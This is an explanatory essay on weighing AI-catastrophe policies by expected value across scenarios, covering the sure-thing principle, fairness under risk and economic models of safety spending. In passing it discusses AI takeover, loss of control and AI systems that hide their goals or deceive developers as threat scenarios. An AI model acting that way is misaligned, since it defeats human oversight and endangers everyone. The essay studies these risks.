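# Whether to assess policies against catastrophic AI risk scenario by scenario or in aggregate

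## Policies, scenarios and the value of a policy

A policy against catastrophic AI risk is a course of action that a government or company adopts to make a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Examples include licensing the most capable models, delaying their release, and paying for defences against engineered diseases. The threshold for calling a disaster catastrophic is partly a matter of convention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

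Nobody who adopts such a policy knows which future will occur. In some futures, the policy prevents the disaster. In others, the disaster happens anyway or would never have happened, and the policy has only downsides. An overall assessment has to combine these cases. Decision theory (the study of how to choose when results are uncertain) and welfare economics (the study of how to judge results for a whole society) both offer ways to do this. Theorists in both fields disagree about whether an assessor can evaluate each possible future separately and add up the results or has to consider all of them together.

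### Expected value

The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, which is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is therefore worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

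Put a policy in place of the umbrella, and in place of the weather everything that the policymaker does not control, and the same arithmetic applies. A scenario is one complete way things may turn out, given a policy. It settles every open fact that bears on the result, such as how capable AI systems become and whether anyone attempts an attack with them, so that once the policymaker has picked a policy exactly one outcome follows. Scenarios exclude one another and together cover every possibility, which is why their probabilities sum to one. The expected value of a policy is the value of its outcome in each scenario times that scenario's probability, summed over all scenarios:

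EV(policy) = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of scenario 1 and v₁ is the value of what the policy leads to in that scenario.

The values must reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as the order of preference. In a second version of the umbrella case, the outcomes keep their ranking, but staying dry with the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking unencumbered 8. Leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Assigning such values to catastrophes is hard, because it requires judging how many times worse human extinction is than a disaster from which civilisation recovers.

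Advocates often describe a policy by its effect on a probability, saying, for example, that a safety rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 6. That doesn't specify the scenarios in which the rule makes a difference. It might avert catastrophe in scenarios with a combined probability of 4 percent, fail in scenarios with a combined 6 percent, and have nothing to avert in the remaining 90. Or it might avert catastrophe in 5 percent and cause one in a further 1 percent, for instance by driving development to a less careful country. If every catastrophe is equally bad and the rule costs the same in every scenario, its expected value is the same in both cases, even though it changes the outcome in a different set of scenarios in each.

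Whether a policy "makes a difference" in a scenario depends on the baseline, which is what would happen in that scenario without the policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a typical baseline called business as usual, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI risk. The experts judged how severe 24 risks would be on that assumption, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The survey calls business as usual a scenario, but in the sense defined above it is closer to a policy, or the lack of one. The experts spread their probabilities over different degrees of severity, so the label covers many possible futures.

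A scenario's contribution to a policy's expected value is the scenario's probability times the difference the policy makes in it compared with a baseline. The choice of baseline cannot change which of two policies has the higher expected value, because the same amount is subtracted from both, but it can change in which scenarios a policy seems to matter. A scenario is unaffected when everyone fares the same whichever of the compared policies the policymaker chooses. A scenario can therefore be unaffected in a comparison of two strict rules even if either rule would do a great deal of good in it compared with no rule.

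### Risk as a list

The word "risk" is a source of muddle here. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) records several uses in current writing: the cause of an unwanted event, the probability of the event, and the probability multiplied by the consequence. Engineers have long had a fuller definition. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, to state a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, a probability and a consequence. The risk of a course of action is the whole set of them:

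R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick object to describing risk as probability times consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same product as the certainty of a thousand deaths, but the list distinguishes them. An analyst can still reduce the list to one figure by putting a value on each level of damage and taking the expected value. Kaplan and Garrick allow this, but warn that it loses a great deal of information. Someone who cares about how widely the possible death tolls vary, or about who would die, can use the list to compute something other than expected value.

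The list needs more detail if it is to show who would suffer. Kaplan and Garrick let the consequence be several numbers, such as lives lost and property lost. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a level of well-being for every person in every scenario. These levels form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each scenario, and much of the dispute about fairness under risk is over whether to combine them across people first or across scenarios first.

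In practice, lists of scenarios are incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, complained that the scenarios to worry about were those its analysts had failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other", to which the analyst must assign a probability, as for every listed scenario. They also point out that the alternatives to nuclear power have unlisted scenarios of their own, so an incomplete list alone is not enough to reject reactors. Both sides of an argument over pausing AI can make the same reply, since pausing and not pausing both have unforeseen consequences.

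Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a lottery. Giving a claim probability 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. This definition suits a first AI catastrophe, since there are no past cases to count, but the probabilities are still hard to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that descriptions of AI scenarios have become increasingly sophisticated while methods for assigning them probabilities remain limited, which makes the descriptions hard to use in comparing policies. Small examples with stipulated probabilities avoid this difficulty and can show whether a method of assessment is sound, though they cannot show how likely any catastrophe is.

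### Scenarios and dangers

Kaplan and Garrick specify in a footnote that the categories of scenario must be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into two of them. Much writing on AI risk uses "scenario" more loosely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) draw on Kaplan and Garrick's definition in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, but build each scenario by tracing a causal path from a hazard to a harm. One path might run from a model with biological expertise, through a malicious user, to the release of a pathogen. Another might run from a flaw in training to a system that nobody can switch off. These scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because both can happen in the same world.

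To avoid confusion, this section uses "danger" to mean a single source of catastrophe, such as loss of control or an engineered pandemic. Chin lists six dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (counted as one), cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. One scenario can include several dangers, and one danger can lead to another. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that competition between developers may weaken safeguards, and that failures inside an organisation may widen an AI system's access. They describe such pathways as "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent". When they assign probabilities, however, they divide the futures that end in permanent loss for humanity into two mutually exclusive groups, those that include a civilisation-scale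 catastrophe and those that do not.

The separate probabilities of different dangers do not determine how likely catastrophe is, because that also depends on how often the dangers occur together. Suppose loss of control and an engineered pandemic each have a probability of 10 percent. If the two are independent, the four possible scenarios are that both strike (1 percent), only loss of control strikes (9 percent), only the pandemic strikes (9 percent), or neither does (81 percent). The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 percent. Adding the two probabilities gives 20 percent because it double-counts the scenario in which both strike. If a shared weakness means that the dangers always occur together, the chance of at least one is only 10 percent, and if they never occur together, it is 20 percent.

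Assessing a policy "scenario by scenario" can mean two things. An assessor may go through complete, mutually exclusive futures and ask what the policy changes in each. Expected value is a sum over such futures, so nothing is counted twice. Or the assessor may go through the dangers, such as loss of control and then pandemics, ask what the policy does about each, and add up the answers. In a future where both dangers strike, this second method can credit the policy twice for saving the same people.

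### North and South

Two regions, North and South, have equal populations. Each region scores 1 if it is protected, 0 if it is struck, and something in between if it is protected but its people end up somewhat less well off. There are two scenarios, each with probability one half. In scenario 1, a catastrophe threatens both regions and the government can defend only one. Policy X defends North completely, while Policy Y defends South a little less well. In scenario 2, the catastrophe strikes only South, and neither policy has any effect.

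| | Scenario 1 (probability ½): North | Scenario 1 (probability ½): South | Scenario 2 (probability ½): North | Scenario 2 (probability ½): South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The example is adapted from one by the economist Peter Diamond. His version, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), has two people in place of the regions and 1 in place of 0.9, so the two options tie on total well-being. With 0.9, preferring Y means accepting less total well-being.

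The simplest way to compute the value of the two policies is to add up well-being within each scenario and take the expected value. X yields a total of 1 in both scenarios, so its expected value is 1. Y yields 0.9 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, so its expected value is 0.95. X's lead of 0.05 comes entirely from scenario 1, where the policies differ by 0.1 and the probability is one half.

The assessor can leave scenario 2 out when computing the scores this way. Without it the scores fall to 0.5 and 0.45, but the gap between them stays the same. The sure-thing principle requires in general that the ranking of two options not depend on scenarios in which they have the same outcome.

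Fairness may change the answer. In scenario 1, X saves only North and Y saves only South, and X does slightly better. Taking scenario 2 into account, North has an even chance of being safe without anyone's help, while South has no chance under X and is safe under Y only if scenario 1 comes about. Some people will find that relevant to what the government should do in scenario 1, which gives them a reason to consider scenario 2 even though neither policy changes anything in it.

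*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) compares two ways of taking fairness into account, which welfare economists call ex post and ex ante evaluation. Ex post evaluation means judging the distribution of well-being within each scenario, then averaging those judgements over the scenarios. Within each scenario, either policy leaves one region protected and one struck. Ex ante evaluation means working out each person's expected well-being over all scenarios, then judging how those expected values are distributed. Policy X gives people in North an expected well-being of 1 and people in South 0, while Y gives them 0.5 and 0.45 respectively.

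Either method needs a view of what makes one distribution better than another. A common one is prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is. *Equality versus Priority*, by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, distinguishes two versions. Final-utility prioritarianism is ex post and gives extra weight to people who end up badly off, while expected-utility prioritarianism is ex ante and gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor.

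## When unaffected scenarios cancel out

In the North and South example, Policy X beats Policy Y by 0.05 whether or not the assessor counts scenario 2. The reason is a line of algebra. Let x₁ be the value of what X leads to in scenario 1 and y₁ the value of what Y leads to there, and so on for the other scenarios. Each scenario has the same probability under both policies, so subtracting one expected value from the other gives

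EV(X) − EV(Y) = p₁ × (x₁ − y₁) + p₂ × (x₂ − y₂) + … + pₙ × (xₙ − yₙ)

Each term is the contribution of one scenario, with Y as the baseline. If the policies do equally well in a scenario, its term is zero, however probable the scenario is and however many people die in it. In the example, the sum is ½ × (1 − 0.9) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.05.

Leaving out scenarios that the policies don't affect can save an assessor a lot of work. For example, someone comparing two rules for releasing AI models does not need to know how good life would be in futures where AI turns out harmless, provided the rules make no difference there.

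Omitting scenario 2 preserves the difference between the two scores but changes their ratio, though. X's score is about 5 percent higher than Y's with both scenarios in the sum, and 11 percent higher without scenario 2. A government that switches policy only for an improvement of at least 10 percent would keep Y in the first case and switch to X in the second.

### Savage's sure-thing principle

The American statistician Leonard Savage made this kind of omission a requirement of rational choice, without first assuming expected value. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he imagines a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would win. Savage concludes that he should buy even though he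 doesn't know who will win.

The sure-thing principle, stated formally, is that if two options lead to the same outcome in some scenario, replacing that outcome with any other shared outcome must not change their ranking. Suppose the catastrophe in scenario 2 of the North and South example strikes both regions, or neither, instead of only South. Under the principle, anyone who preferred X before must still prefer it.

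The usual defence is that only one scenario will happen. If it is scenario 2, the choice between X and Y makes no difference. If it is scenario 1, scenario 2 never happens, and it is hard to see how something that never happens could make saving North better or worse. Another defence concerns what people might learn before they act. Suppose an official prefers Y now but would prefer X on learning that scenario 1 will happen. Since X and Y are equally good in scenario 2, the official expects to regret Y in the only case where the choice matters, and might even pay to avoid hearing the news.

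Many people's choices still violate the principle, and some philosophers defend those choices. Accepting the principle also doesn't settle how to measure value. Combined with Savage's other axioms, it implies maximising expected value on some scale, but that scale could count lives, total well-being, or well-being with extra weight for the worst off. Nor does the principle settle when two outcomes are the same. If it matters in itself that South never had a chance, a description that lists only who is safe at the end is incomplete. The principle doesn't justify ignoring a scenario merely because the same people survive in it whichever policy is chosen.

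### Where the cancellation fails

That last mistake is probably the easiest to make about AI policy. Suppose again that a safety rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 6 and never causes one. The world is then safe anyway in 90 percent of cases, doomed anyway in 6 percent and rescued by the rule in 4 percent. Suppose also that a catastrophe destroys 100 units of value and the rule loses 5, through slower growth and higher prices. An assessor who drops the 96 percent of cases in which survival doesn't depend on the rule calculates a gain of 0.04 × (100 − 5) = 3.8 and approves the rule. But people also lose the 5 units in the safe world, and in the doomed one before the disaster comes. Those losses contribute −4.5 and −0.3, so the correct total is −1.

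So a policy can still matter in scenarios where it makes no difference to survival. Dropping both the safe and the doomed scenarios would make any rule costing less than 100 look worthwhile, whereas the full sum sets the limit at 4. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, compares such spending to insurance, which costs money immediately and may never visibly pay off. Delaying a safe technology has a similar downside when it would have cured diseases sooner.

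A different error comes from sorting futures by something the policy influences. Someone might argue that AI either will cause a catastrophe or won't. If it does, the safety rule will have been a waste, and if it doesn't, the rule will have been unnecessary, so the government is better off without the rule either way. The ancient "idle argument" against calling a doctor has the same form. Suppose that the rule now imposes a loss of only 1 unit. Within each category the government is 1 unit worse off with the rule, but the rule makes catastrophe less likely. The expected loss is 10 without the rule and 6 + 1 = 7 with it.

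The remedy is to sort futures by facts the policymaker doesn't control, such as whether the world is safe, doomed or rescuable. Where that isn't possible, the assessor has to estimate the probability of each category separately under each policy. A category with the same value under both policies still affects the comparison if one policy makes it more likely.

Cancellation also requires a method that adds up value across scenarios, and some methods don't. For example, a government might rank policies by their worst possible outcome. If the worst outcome is a loss of 5 under a strict rule and a loss of 10 under a lax one, it chooses the strict rule. Now add a scenario in which a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 under either rule. Both rules then have the same worst outcome, so the government no longer has a reason to prefer the strict one, even though the choice of rule makes no difference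 in the added scenario. Ex ante evaluation can also be sensitive to shared scenarios, because it combines each person's prospects before judging how fairly they are distributed.

Finally, the assessor has to judge every option on the same scenarios. Suppose the North and South example also includes a Policy Z. In scenario 1, Z gives North half protection, worth 0.5, and South none. In scenario 2, it keeps enough in reserve to give South protection worth 0.8, while North is safe at 1 as before. Z comes last on scenario 1 alone, but its expected value over both scenarios is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.15, the highest of the three. Scenario 2 was irrelevant to the choice between X and Y, but it matters once Z is an option because Z changes the outcome there.

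Judging each policy only in the scenarios where it works is even worse. By that test, a stockpile of medicines that gains 100 units in 2 percent of scenarios looks better than a monitoring system that gains 60 units in 10 percent, even though the stockpile's expected gain is 2 units and the monitoring system's is 6.

### Money in scenarios where people die anyway

The safety rule example assumed that people in the doomed world bear the full cost, which is debatable. A sacrifice made years before a disaster is real, but money that people would have saved for later is worth nothing to them if they die before spending it. If the cost counts only for survivors, the highest cost at which the rule is worthwhile rises from 4 units to about 4.3. If 50 percent of scenarios are doomed, 46 percent safe and 4 percent rescuable, it rises to 8.

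Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the dead-anyway effect. They consider someone who values money more in life than in death and can pay to reduce the chance of dying by a fixed amount. The higher the initial risk, the more likely the payment comes out of money the person would not have lived to use. In their numerical example, a person with a wealth of 50 would pay up to 13.7 to cut the risk of death from 6.25 percent to zero, 15.7 to cut it from 25 percent to 18.75 percent, and 19.5 to cut it from 50 percent to 43.75 percent.

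In Russian roulette, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to remove one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser hold that a rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because with three bullets left there is still an even chance of being dead and having no use for the money. They also describe a high-payment effect that works in the other direction, because someone who has already spent a lot on safety is poorer and feels the loss of each further dollar more.

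The fixed size of the reduction matters here, because adding a second, independent danger has a different effect. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing a person and a pandemic has a 50 percent chance. Removing the danger from AI then reduces the overall chance of death from 55 percent to 50, a gain of 5 points instead of 10. The pandemic halves the benefit of protection and, if money is worthless to the dead, also halves the expected cost, so the person should pay exactly as much as if there were no pandemic. This is an instance of the sure-thing principle, because whether the person paid makes no difference if the pandemic kills them.

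If the money would have gone to heirs, the expected cost shrinks by less than the benefit and the person should pay less. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) likewise find that background mortality risk lowers willingness to pay under reasonable assumptions. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large, but is negligible when it is small. So background risk raises willingness to pay when it means a higher starting level of the risk that the policy reduces by a fixed amount, but generally not when it means a separate danger that may kill the person the policy saved.

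The wish to provide for heirs can reverse Pratt and Zeckhauser's result even without a second danger. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that the original explanation assumes there is no market in life insurance or annuities. A parent who can't buy enough insurance to replace their earnings may value an extra dollar more if they die than if they survive. A higher risk of dying then gives that parent a reason to keep money rather than spend it on safety. Breyer and Felder describe the evidence on actual behavior as inconclusive, and cite a questionnaire study in which respondents mostly offered more for safety when the initial risk was smaller.

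Human extinction leaves no heirs, which removes this complication and makes money saved for later worthless. Whether a government should spend more for that reason depends on who pays. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that public spending should correct for the dead-anyway effect, because a patient close to death would spend other people's money too freely. They think that among equally wealthy people, the last dollar the government spends on each group should reduce risk by the same amount. But their correction depends on the difference between what a dollar is worth to the person at risk and what it is worth to people in general. When a danger threatens everyone equally, there is no difference, so the correction has no effect.

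### A government cost-benefit test

Governments can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without relying on a theory of extinction or giving any weight to future generations. American agencies already value safety measures at about $10 million for each death they expect to prevent. Suppose that a programme costing $500 billion prevents, in one future out of a thousand, a catastrophe that would kill half of a population of 340 million. It saves 170,000 lives in expectation, worth $1.7 trillion. If the government pays immediately but the lives are saved ten years later, a steep discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to about $860 billion. The benefit exceeds the cost as long as the programme prevents the catastrophe in at least one future out of about 1,700.

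All of the benefit comes from that one future in a thousand, but taxpayers bear the cost in all of them. Whether the other 999 futures are safe or doomed makes no difference to the test, as long as the programme does no further good or harm there. An assessor who left those futures out would count the whole benefit but only a thousandth of the cost.

The valuation is less reliable than the arithmetic because agencies infer the $10 million from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. In the one scenario where the programme works, it values the 170 million deaths averted at $1,700 trillion, which no country could pay. The figure makes sense for valuing a small reduction in everyone's risk, but much less sense for valuing the rescue of people who would otherwise die.

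### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds a model around the same value of life. A population of identical people gives up a share of its income for ten years to reduce the risk from AI. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger never returns. If nobody spends anything, the chance of extinction is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. It values a life at $10 million, which equals about 180 years of average consumption, or roughly 120 once Jones allows for ten years of ageing and discounting.

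On these assumptions, the best policy in the March 2025 version of the paper is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. The best spending is 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if the population cares about one future generation of its own size.

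The baseline spending saves humanity in about 0.33 percent of scenarios. In 99 percent, AI would have been harmless without it, and in 0.67 percent, everyone dies despite it. Jones assumes people pay before they know which scenario they are in, so the cost rightly falls in all of them.

Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. With a life valued at 120 years' consumption, cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.4 years' income. By Jones's own calculation, even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' income. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model's first period lasts ten years but is counted as one year's consumption, while the value of remaining life is measured in single years. When all ten years are counted, optimal spending under the same equations is zero at the baseline. It becomes positive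 once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, and is 15.8 percent of GDP when the initial risk is 10 percent.

Jones's general conclusion may therefore hold for people who think the risk is high. The paper cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A 1 percent risk is too low to support the baseline figure, though measures that are cheaper or more effective than the model assumes could still be worthwhile.

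Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also runs the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and is zero in 33.1 percent of runs, typically because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. The problem with the ten-year period also affects these figures. In addition, each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true values, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average may not be its best choice. An expected-value calculation for spending 8 percent has to include the losses in the runs where the best level is zero.

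### How much risk to accept

A choice about whether to develop a dangerous technology can leave out more than a choice about how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI, meaning systems that do every economically valuable task better than people. Their tree of possible futures has four uncertain steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals are then incompatible with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they are compatible at first, there is still a probability p₄ that nobody can correct them when they go wrong later. Either failure leads to extinction or permanent loss of control:

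p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each step has a probability of one half, the total is about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner work out how much risk is acceptable by imagining a planner who acts for everyone's benefit and discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year forever. If an AI that shares human goals takes over, consumption grows by 30 percent a year. If the AI doesn't share those goals, everyone dies at once. In the preferred version, where extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extra consumption loses value more slowly, so that well-being can rise without limit (a logarithmic scale), the threshold is 45 percent.

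Neither threshold depends on p₁ or p₂, because the futures without a takeover cancel out. The calculation gives all of them the same growth rate, whether the planner allows transformative AI or forbids it. This is a simplification, since Growiec and Prettner say elsewhere in the paper that transformative AI would raise growth somewhat even if people stayed in charge. Including that extra growth would bring these futures back into the sum, where they would favor development.

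The gap between 0.28 and 45 percent comes from how much the planner values the good future. In the preferred version, well-being has a ceiling, so the value of growth depends on how close people already are to it. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed for survival, and their results imply that people start out with about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, growth adds almost nothing to well-being, so almost no risk is worth taking for it. If people start at 50 times the minimum instead, the same formulas give a threshold of about 9 percent. The finding that transformative AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on this starting point.

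Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make a takeover safe. On the logarithmic scale, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Consumption in the good future grows so fast that the remaining eighth equals what people would have had about seven years earlier, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. If consumption starts at 50 times the minimum, the planner would still give up about 75 percent. The benefit comes from the 10 percent of cases in which everyone would have died, while people in the other 90 percent give up consumption and gain nothing.

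Growiec and Prettner take these figures as evidence of a "colossal" underinvestment in safety research. But the figures are the most that complete safety could be worth, and the model doesn't include how much safety a given budget buys. In Jones's model, that quantity determines whether to spend a lot or nothing. Growiec and Prettner also don't price a tax that begins before anyone knows whether a takeover will happen. People would pay that tax even in futures without a takeover, so those futures could no longer drop out of the calculation.

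Other causes of extinction enter both models through the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant yearly chance of extinction from causes such as an asteroid or a nuclear war has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount, provided that AI policy doesn't change that chance. With a 2 percent yearly chance, the rate rises from 3 to 5 percent, and on the logarithmic scale the share of consumption worth giving up for a safe takeover falls from 87.5 percent to about 81 percent. A danger that the policy can't influence may therefore affect the policy's value. If the asteroid would have killed everyone before the policy had any costs or benefits, the scenario is unaffected and cancels out. If it hits thirty years after the policy has prevented an AI catastrophe, the assessor has to count only the thirty years that the policy gained.

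## Concentrating on the scenarios where action can help

Some people who work on AI safety believe they can't influence most possible futures, either because AI turns out to be easy to control and humanity survives whatever they do, or because controlling it is too hard and everyone dies anyway. So they plan for the remaining futures, however improbable. One reader made this case in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) until 2040. The reader is 98 percent confident of extinction or loss of human control if AI research continues roughly as it has, and would put most effort into preparing for unlikely futures "in which we get lucky". For example, politicians might suddenly become willing to restrain AI, and somebody would need a workable plan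 ready.

This approach is partly right, because action usually makes the most difference when neither catastrophe nor survival is close to certain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research. The same rule for diverting it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent under a pessimistic assumption about the danger, and from 25 to 14 percent under an optimistic one. In both cases, the rule removes about half of the danger that builds up over the period, which in this kind of model raises the chance of survival to roughly its square root (from 0.25 to about 0.5, or from 0.75 to about 0.87). By the same formula, halving the danger adds only about 1 percentage point if survival starts at 0.01 percent, and half a point if it starts at 99 percent. The largest possible gain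 is 25 points, when survival starts at 25 percent.

These results show why an assessor can often neglect futures near either end of the scale, as long as the options also have the same costs and side effects there. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because Gan presents them as a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk.

### Conditional value and contribution

A project's contribution to expected value depends on how much difference it makes in the kind of future it suits best, which is its conditional value, and on how likely that kind of future is. People who have set the hopeless futures aside are tempted to choose projects by conditional value alone.

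Suppose one project raises the chance of survival from 0 to 50 percent in a group of scenarios with a combined probability of 2 percent. Another raises it from 60 to 65 percent in a group with a combined probability of 40 percent. Within its own scenarios, the first project adds ten times as much as the second, 50 points against 5. But it adds only 0.02 × 50 = 1 point to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds 0.4 × 5 = 2. The second project is easy to undervalue because most of the people it protects would have survived without it.

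A long shot can still be the better choice. If the first project costs a quarter as much as the second, it adds twice as much to the chance of survival per dollar. Even at equal cost, it would be better if its scenarios were more than 4 percent likely, and few people can tell 2 percent from 4 when guessing about the future of AI.

Growing pessimism affects this calculation unevenly. If someone's estimate of the chance that AI threatens to take over rises from 1 to 60 percent, they should value work on preventing a takeover 60 times as highly. But their estimate of the chance of a future without that threat falls only from 99 to 40 percent, so work that is useful only in such a future keeps about two fifths of its value. Two people who disagree widely about the danger can therefore agree that this second kind of work is worth doing, though they will disagree about how it compares with preventing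 a takeover.

Doomed futures also matter when one of the options does some good before the catastrophe. For example, a donor might be choosing between AI safety research and malaria prevention. A child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, or only 10 if an AI catastrophe comes. If the chance of catastrophe is 98 percent, saving the child adds 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 11 years in expectation. A donor who ignored the doomed futures would count only 1.2 of those years.

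### Assuming a convenient world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, warned against a corrupted version of this reasoning in his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". He thought that humanity was almost certainly doomed, and that people were avoiding that conclusion by making convenient assumptions. For example, someone proposes a plan that works only if AI systems are honest about their goals. They reason that everyone will die if the systems aren't honest, so they may as well assume that they are. They then deal with the next obstacle in the same way. After five such assumptions, each with an independent probability of one half, they are planning for about 3 percent of possible futures and probably haven't noticed. Yudkowsky would allow at most one such assumption.

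Official plans can have the same weakness. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would hold is 43 percent. The post argues that plans with several ways to succeed are better. If a plan had two independent routes to safety, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 75 percent.

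Yudkowsky's warning is compatible with ignoring hopeless futures. If options X and Y do equally well in those futures, leaving them out doesn't change which option is better. The schemer's mistake is to judge each scheme on a different set of futures. If X succeeds only in one 3 percent of futures and Y only in a different 10 percent, each looks certain to succeed when judged only on the futures where it works. Over the combined 13 percent, X succeeds 23 percent of the time and Y 77 percent.

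*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from April 2022, takes its advice from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should play as though that card is coming, because otherwise they will lose whatever they do. The post distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for anyone to survive. If every route to survival requires a method for catching AI systems that deceive their developers, then working on that method is not wishful thinking, even if the other requirements will probably not be met in time.

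Several readers of the post replied that a card player knows what is in the deck. Nobody has such a list for AI, and a drastic scheme might ruin chances of survival that its inventor never noticed. Even small effects on nearly hopeless futures add up when there are many such futures. For example, the project that adds 1 point to the chance of survival by working in 2 percent of futures could do more harm than good. Its supporters regard the other 98 percent as hopeless, but those futures might in fact offer a 3 percent chance of survival for reasons nobody has foreseen. If the project halved this chance by destroying trust between governments, it would lower the overall chance of survival by 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47 points, more than the 1 point it adds.

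Yudkowsky proposed maximising the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that doubling tiny odds feels like an achievement. Applied to humanity's overall chance of survival, this ranks options exactly as the plain probability does, because the two rise together. It goes wrong if someone calculates the log odds separately for each kind of future and averages them. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. Raising survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent in one doubles the odds, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent in the other multiplies them by only 1.5. Averaging the log odds therefore favours the first change, even though it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 5.

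### Which worlds a policy saves

A policy's value depends on how good the worlds it rescues are, and those worlds may be unlike the average surviving world. The analysis so far has treated all surviving worlds as equally good.

Suppose half of all possible worlds are peaceful and worth 100 if they survive, while the other half are quarrelsome and worth 20. An asteroid would destroy 10 percent of each kind. Nuclear war would destroy 2 percent of the peaceful worlds and 18 percent of the quarrelsome ones. Each danger destroys 10 percent of worlds overall, so preventing either one saves the same number. But preventing the asteroid gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 6, while preventing the war gains 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 20 = 2.8. If life in the quarrelsome worlds were bad enough to be worth −20, preventing the war would be a loss of 0.8.

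The link between a danger and the quality of the worlds it threatens may be much weaker than this. If the long-run future depends mostly on very general facts, such as what technology makes possible and what people want, a world saved from war is worth about as much as any other. A programme that prevents war might also make the world more peaceful. With AI, though, some link seems likely. A last-minute technical fix that helps mainly when reckless companies are in the lead would save worlds in which those companies control very powerful AI.

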